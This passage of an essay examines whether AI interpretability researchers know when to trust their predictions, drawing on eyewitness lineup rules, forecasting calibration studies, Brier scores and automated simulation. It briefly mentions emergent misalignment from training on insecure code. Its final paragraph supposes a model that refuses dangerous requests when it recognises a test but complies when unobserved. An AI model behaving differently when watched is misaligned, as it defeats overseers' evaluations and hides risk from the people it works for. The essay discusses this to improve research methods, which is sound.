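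The original result was still unexpected despite these disputes, since the respondents were surprised that it happened at all. But the disputes mean that two researchers could have made the same forecast in words and disagreed afterwards about whether it came true.

### Experts who know when they are guessing

The best evidence on whether scientists know when they can predict an experiment comes from outside AI research. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. One describes a comparison of two capuchin monkey species, and the task is to predict which was more tolerant of its companions and better at solving puzzles. Other questions require a number or a short description of the result.

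Experts, about three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions in their own fields and were right only about 20% of the time. They rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time when they judged prediction impossible and about 80% of the time when they judged it very feasible. Their confidence in their answers also rose with accuracy.

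A person with low skill can still give informative ratings, because skill is how many questions she gets right, while informative ratings separate those questions from the ones she gets wrong. Suppose 100 questions each received either the lowest or the highest rating. An overall accuracy of 20% would then mean that 20 questions received the highest rating and 80 the lowest. The table compares the experts with an AI model whose ratings are unrelated to its accuracy.

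| How the forecaster rated the questions | Number of questions | Experts right | AI model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The experts and the model each get 20 questions right. But a laboratory could skip the 20 experiments that the experts called predictable and be wrong about only four of them. It could not safely skip any experiment on the model's advice, because that advice does not distinguish the model's correct answers from its mistakes.

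The second column of results is close to what Sehwag and colleagues found. They tested 15 models, which scored between 14% and 26% overall. The models' accuracy was about 20% whether or not they rated an outcome as predictable, and they often reported high confidence. Yet they did better on the questions that human experts had rated as feasible, so the experts' ratings identified which questions were easier for the models better than the models' own ratings did. The newest models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than those in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Current models may be better at judging which outcomes they can predict.

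One expert's answer suggests that a good feasibility rating can come from knowing a closely related measurement, which is a much better reason for confidence than finding an explanation easy to follow. Asked to predict a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei, the expert remembered that an earlier run of the same experiment had found about 0.4, gave that as the answer, and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40.

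The gap between 5% and 80% may make the experts' judgement look somewhat better than it was. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so random guessing on a typical mix would get at least 10% right. The experts got only 5% right on the questions they called impossible, which suggests that fewer of those were multiple choice. They may therefore have partly been recognising an easy format rather than a predictable experiment. Some experts may also have seen the published results.

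The highest rating must also have been fairly rare. Answers with this rating were right 80% of the time, but only 20% of all answers were right, so at most a quarter of answers can have received it. Eyewitnesses who saw the culprit from far away were rarely confident either.

### Does this carry over to AI research?

Sehwag and colleagues left out computational fields, and Wen and colleagues did not ask their AI researchers how confident they were, so neither study can show whether AI researchers know which of their own forecasts to trust.

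There is some reason to expect that AI researchers know when they can forecast a result. A researcher who has seen a training method work on five similar models has the same kind of evidence as the physicist who remembered an earlier measurement. Wen and colleagues' pairs may have contained few cases like this. If so, the researchers might have rated nearly every pair as unpredictable, and they would have been right.

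One reason for doubt is that AI research has fewer well-tested laws than physics and chemistry, where such laws make some outcomes predictable before anyone runs the experiment. Another is that AI models change quickly, so a researcher's experience may come from models unlike the one she is forecasting. She could then feel that she has relevant evidence when she does not.

The emergent misalignment result may be an example. If asked in 2024 whether training a model to write insecure code would make it praise Hitler, many AI researchers would probably have called the question easy and answered no. One such case is weak evidence of how often this happens, because people remember it for being surprising. Even the scientists in SciPredict were wrong on about one in five of the outcomes they had called very feasible to predict.

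The experts in both studies also worked from written descriptions of ideas and experiments. An interpretability researcher has a diagram or a set of named features as well, and nobody has tested how this affects her sense of which outcomes are predictable. It might help her recognise the cases she can forecast, but it might also make an unpredictable case feel predictable, as the biomarker chart did for people who thought it showed what had raised one patient's risk.

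## How could researchers make their confidence in an explanation informative?

An interpretability researcher can test how a tool affects her judgement by recording her predictions, and how sure she is of each, with and without it. Suppose that without the tool she predicts whether a model will refuse each of 200 requests, and with the tool she does the same for 200 similar requests. The results below are invented.

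| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions at 95% confidence | 40, of which 38 right (95%) | 120, of which 90 right (75%) |
| Less confident predictions | 160 at 65%, of which 102 right (64%) | 80 at 70%, of which 54 right (68%) |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 72% |
| Average confidence | 71% | 85% |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.22 |

If she counted only correct predictions, she would conclude that the tool had helped a little. But a colleague who acted on the predictions she made with 95% confidence would have made 2 mistakes in 40 when she worked without the tool and 30 in 120 when she used it.

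The *Brier score* takes both accuracy and confidence into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so a lower score is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of predictions, p is her confidence that a prediction is right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct prediction at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. Her two scores are therefore

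without the tool: (38 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025 + 102 × 0.1225 + 58 × 0.4225) / 200 = 0.1945

with the tool: (90 × 0.0025 + 30 × 0.9025 + 54 × 0.09 + 26 × 0.49) / 200 = 0.2245

The 30 confident mistakes account for about 60% of the second score. For comparison, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

A single score doesn't show what went wrong. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, use a standard way of splitting the score into three parts:

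Brier score = difficulty + miscalibration − discrimination

Difficulty is the variance of the outcomes. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of predictions that come true at that confidence. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share that come true, so it is large when confident predictions do much better than unsure ones. For the researcher, the parts are

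without the tool: 0.2100 + 0.0001 − 0.0156 = 0.1945

with the tool: 0.2016 + 0.0243 − 0.0014 = 0.2245

Miscalibration rose sharply, but she could correct for that by learning that she is now right about 75% of the time when she says she is 95% confident. The loss of discrimination is harder to repair. With the tool, she is right 75% of the time when she feels sure and 68% when she doesn't, so her confidence hardly indicates which predictions to trust. Even if she corrected her confidence levels perfectly, her score would be about 0.200, slightly worse than without the tool.

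With only 200 predictions in each condition, luck could easily explain both the two-point gain in accuracy and the worse Brier score. The fall from 95% to 75% is too large to be luck, provided the mistakes are independent and don't all come from one wrong rule. She should also choose at random which requests to judge with the tool, because if she judged all 200 without it first, practice could explain some of the change.

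### Borrowing the lineup rules

The five rules for a good police lineup suggest how to design such a test. The steps proposed below adapt those rules for researchers by analogy. The evidence for the rules comes from witnesses, so the steps still need to be tested with researchers.

| Rule for the police | Step for researchers |
|---|---|
| Include one suspect and several fillers | Mix the favoured explanation with false ones |
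| Don't let the suspect stand out | Make the false explanations equally detailed, and choose test inputs without regard to the favourite |
| Warn that the culprit may be absent | Allow the answer "none of these" |
| Use an administrator who doesn't know the suspect | Don't tell the person who runs the test which explanation is the favourite |
| Record confidence immediately | Record a probability for each prediction before seeing any outputs or talking to colleagues |

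Suppose the researcher believes that violent words trigger refusals, and has a set of word scores that seems to support this. A colleague prepares five false sets in the same format, perhaps by using scores from a copy of the model with randomised weights. Other people each receive one of the six sets, without knowing whether it is real, and use it to predict the model's responses.

If researchers are 85% confident in an explanation on average, whether they see genuine scores or false ones, the format alone is producing their confidence. An outsider then can't use that confidence to judge whether the explanation is right. A researcher can't discover this problem by testing only her favourite explanation.

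The researcher can't take this test for a behaviour she has explained, because she would recognise her own explanation. Jennifer Thompson had a similar problem at the live lineup, because she had already picked out Ronald Cotton's photograph. But the researcher could take the test for a behaviour that a colleague has studied and she has not.

False explanations are harder to choose than lineup fillers, because a made-up explanation may turn out to be partly true, whereas the police can pick people they know did not commit the crime. More than 45,000 explanations perfectly fitted the tiny network that computes XOR. The colleague therefore needs to check that each false explanation gives wrong predictions for at least some inputs.

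*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for cases where competing explanations predict different results. In one of its examples, mice had to wait before making a movement, and activity on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each side might have been maintaining this activity independently, the two might have been acting as backups for each other, or each might have needed the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Together, these results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other.

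The paper's proposals cover the whole path from an observation to a claim about a mechanism:

- Researchers should ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it.
- They should treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
- They should check whether the model uses the information they have found in it.
- They should distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
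- They should work out how the parts depend on one another.
- They should look for what stays the same when conditions change, for example when they train the model again from a different random start.

These principles would help a researcher decide which claim her evidence supports. But none of them requires her to state how sure she is, so she could follow all six and still be badly calibrated.

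Looking for requests on which the explanations disagree also conflicts with choosing test inputs without regard to the researcher's favourite explanation. These requests may be rare or strange, so her accuracy on them is weak evidence of her accuracy on ordinary ones. It would be sensible to use two sets of requests and score them separately. A random sample would show how far to trust her confidence in normal use, and a set of disagreements, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, would help show which explanation is right.

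The "none of these" answer is useful only if it is sometimes correct, so some people should get only false explanations to choose from. There is evidence from another field that people too readily accept a single idea presented to them. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries. Some estimated the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the reverse. The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%.

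Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and he recommends that analysts weigh several possibilities at once. A researcher who sees one polished explanation of a refusal may likewise struggle to imagine how it could be wrong. Showing her rival explanations lets her weigh it against alternatives.

Researchers can keep the administrator ignorant more easily than the police can, because a program can choose the requests, display the explanations and compare each prediction with the output without hinting at which explanation the researchers favour. People still have to decide what counts as a refusal, and they should fix that rule before they see the outputs. Otherwise someone who hopes the explanation is right may count a borderline answer as a refusal when doing so supports the explanation.

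A researcher who has time for only one step should write down a probability for each prediction before running the model. This step takes only a few seconds and has particularly strong support from eyewitness research.

### Outcomes and praise

A researcher gets *outcome feedback* when she makes a prediction and then learns what happened. If she predicts a refusal and the model answers, she learns that her prediction was wrong. Confirming feedback suggests that she was right whether or not she was. A colleague who looks at her diagram and says "that makes a lot of sense" might well have said the same about a false one.

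A neat plot could work in the same way. If she tries ten ways of displaying a feature and keeps the one with the clearest pattern, the plot may reassure her without containing any new evidence. The findings on witnesses don't establish whether praise or a neat plot inflates researchers' confidence, or by how much. The studies of explained models by Baer and colleagues, Hase and Bansal, and Kaur and colleagues did not compare people who received praise with people who did not. The 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of plots, but it compared practitioners with and without charts, not neat charts with messy ones. A simple, direct test of praise would be to have a program show a randomly chosen message of approval or disapproval after each prediction, as Bell and colleagues did with witnesses.

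The case for outcome feedback rests partly on weather forecasters, who get a lot of it. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that American forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Bickel and colleagues later examined almost 13 million rain forecasts from three providers. In the cooler half of the year, the US National Weather Service's next-day forecasts gave an average chance of rain of 20.1%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. For three days ahead, the average forecast was only 16.8%. Bickel and colleagues counted missing forecasts as 0%, but the service usually left out forecasts of 10% as well, which may explain some of the shortfall.

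An average forecast close to the observed frequency is only a weak sign of calibration, because a forecaster who gave the same 22% chance every day would do just as well. It is hard to attribute the forecasters' success to feedback, since they also have good measurements and computer models.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked more generally when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had long studied mistakes in judgement and Klein skilled experts, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't say how. People who pick shares or forecast politics many years ahead lack reliable cues, so experience makes them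 more confident without making them much better.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so infected the people he had suspected. A researcher who writes her own test requests could, in a milder way, also cause the results she predicts. If she unconsciously repeats the phrasing of requests the model refused before, the model may refuse the new ones because of that phrasing, and she will conclude that she was right about violent words.

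Experiments suggest that people often don't learn enough from outcomes alone. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Learning the outcomes had very little effect. *Calibration feedback*, a summary of how often their forecasts came true at each level of confidence, did improve their calibration. This makes sense because a person can blame bad luck for one failed 90% prediction, but not easily for 40 failures in 100.

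The results are mixed. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* found that the benefits of outcome feedback lasted after the feedback stopped, and that more feedback did not help further. But the feedback also made people's forecasts more erratic, so it had no clear effect on overall error. Sieck and Arkes (2005) had people guess whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Neither outcome feedback nor ordinary calibration feedback reduced their overconfidence, but more intensive calibration feedback did. It also made people more willing to use an equation that was right 77% of the time.

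When calibration feedback works, it tends to work fast. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 judgements, and almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suggest that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. They could already tell fairly well which answers were more likely to be right, but the numbers they gave had been too extreme.

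The national security officials in Friedman's study were also overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.250. Officials randomly chosen to spend about two minutes first reading about earlier groups' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. Greater caution accounted for 91% of that improvement, but their score was still worse than 0.250.

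### What feedback doesn't teach

Making someone more cautious is different from teaching her to tell good predictions from bad ones. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, measured the two separately in 84 students who knew little about art. The students estimated the probability that each artwork in a set of slides came from the later of two periods. Then one group received a few minutes of personal calibration feedback, another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task, before they all judged new slides. Overconfidence in the table is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

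| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, hard slides | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Accuracy, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Overconfidence, easy slides | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |

Calibration feedback made students less overconfident, but they learned almost nothing about art from it. The lecture made them much better at the hard slides, but on the easy ones their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. An interpretability tool resembles the lecture because it provides information about the thing to be predicted, so it could also raise confidence faster than accuracy, as in the invented example, where overconfidence rose from one point to 13. Better information won't necessarily make researchers better judges of their own predictions,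 which is a good reason to give them calibration feedback along with any new tool.

People can also become too cautious. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course that took three to four hours. On one task, the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and less so afterward. On the other task, they judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. They were underconfident before the course and more underconfident afterward. The study had no control group, but the opposite results on the two tasks suggest that the course mainly lowered confidence and did little to improve people's sense of when they were right.

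Researchers need to see their own calibration records before taking such a course. It would help those who usually overstate their confidence, but those who are already well calibrated might get worse.

People may still feel they understand something after seeing a clear record of how their predictions turned out. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure that he understood each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. Baer and colleagues' participants still claimed to understand an AI after making 20 practice predictions and seeing the answers. Correcting the confidence she reports may therefore be more practical for a researcher than waiting for the feeling to change.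 If the predictions she felt 95% sure of have come true 75% of the time, she can report 75% the next time she feels that sure.

### Letting a language model predict

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive. In *automated simulation*, a language model replaces the human predictor. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare explanations built from concepts. Concepts are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers label, for example, with the words that activate them most strongly. The explained models classified short texts, such as biographies by profession and film reviews by sentiment.

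In each test, the simulator first received a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that mattered most for each class. In most versions, it then received examples with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that had influenced each output. Finally, it predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations. Its score was the share it predicted correctly. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with one simulator, GPT-4o-mini, for about seven dollars.

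Three simulators ranked the explanation methods in much the same order. In the largest set of tests, two methods based on standard data compression techniques ranked below giving no explanation. A researcher who liked their output would want to know this before relying on it.

Automated simulation can therefore help separate how useful an explanation is for prediction from how much a researcher likes it. It could also help choose the false explanations for a lineup. If a supposedly false explanation improves the simulator's predictions as much as the genuine one, it is probably too accurate to use as a false one.

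A good score may still have other causes. When the classes had their real names, explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because the simulator inferred the classes without using the concepts. Explanations clearly helped when Poché and colleagues renamed the classes "Class_0" and so on, but the sham explanation in Poché's later work showed that revealing what "Class_0" stands for can be enough to raise the score. A bad score may mean either that the explanation contains nothing useful or that the simulator failed to use it.

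Poché and colleagues say there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods in the same order. Even if they would, the simulator's score could not show whether a particular researcher's confidence is informative. A Brier score calculated from the simulator's probabilities would measure the simulator's calibration. Measuring the researcher's calibration requires collecting her own predictions.

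### Where the comparison with witnesses breaks down

A witness tries to recognise one person from one event, but a researcher uses an explanation to make claims about many kinds of input, and her calibration may differ between them. If predictions she makes with 95% confidence about single requests come true 95% of the time, that is little evidence that her predictions about long conversations are as well calibrated. Kahneman and Klein point out that most professionals have similarly uneven expertise. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People also find it hard to tell where their own skill ends.

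A more worrying difference is that a witness who had a poor view can often tell that her memory is weak and becomes less confident, while a researcher using a faulty tool may get no such warning. A heatmap in the wrong place looks just as sharp as one in the right place. This may be why incorrect heatmaps in Baer and colleagues' experiment reduced people's predictive skill much more than their sense of understanding.

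According to Kahneman and Klein, people often base their confidence on how well their information fits together rather than on how good it is. A faulty tool can produce ten diagrams that agree because they all contain the same fault. A researcher who trusts them is like the shop clerk who confidently picked a man out of a lineup after seeing his photograph in a newspaper. Lineup rules can't fix this for a witness, but seeing false explanations in the same format would at least give researchers a chance to notice if they find the tool's explanations convincing whether or not they are true.

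Researchers have a large advantage over eyewitnesses because they can practise. A researcher can make 200 predictions in a day and run the model right after each one to see whether she was correct. This gives her the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Whether she also has a regular environment depends on the behaviour she studies. Refusals on one fixed model may follow patterns that she can learn, but those patterns may change in a new version of the model.

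### Why not just test the model?

A researcher who wants to know whether a model will refuse a request can send it the request. When testing is this easy, a thousand results are usually better evidence than her confidence. Her confidence matters for situations that testing can't reach, including some that would be dangerous to create.

Her calibration is also hardest to check in these situations, because nobody can score a prediction without an outcome. Her record on ordinary requests is some evidence, but calibration often carries over poorly from one kind of task to another. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. In Kelly and Mandel's study, analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other, although both tasks were about city populations.

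Rare failures are also hard to measure. Suppose the researcher makes 200 predictions at 99.9% confidence and all of them come true. If her real error rate were 1.5%, she would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 200 right (0.985 to the power of 200 is about 0.05). So 200 successes can't reliably distinguish an error rate of one in 1,000 from one in 67, and that difference is very important if the error is releasing a dangerous model.

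She can partly get round this by treating some testable situations as if they were untestable. For example, she could develop her account of refusals using only single requests, then state probabilities for long role-play conversations before anyone runs them. A colleague could repeat this with other languages, or with the next version of the model. If the predictions she gave a 95% probability came true 93% of the time on familiar requests, 85% in a new language and 70% in role-play, an outsider would know to discount her confidence as the situation became less familiar. A figure that stayed near 95% each time would be much more reassuring.

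This kind of rehearsal covers only differences that someone has thought of and can reproduce. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests whenever it recognises a test but complies when it believes nobody is checking. A researcher who predicts the refusals will build up an excellent record without learning about the compliance.
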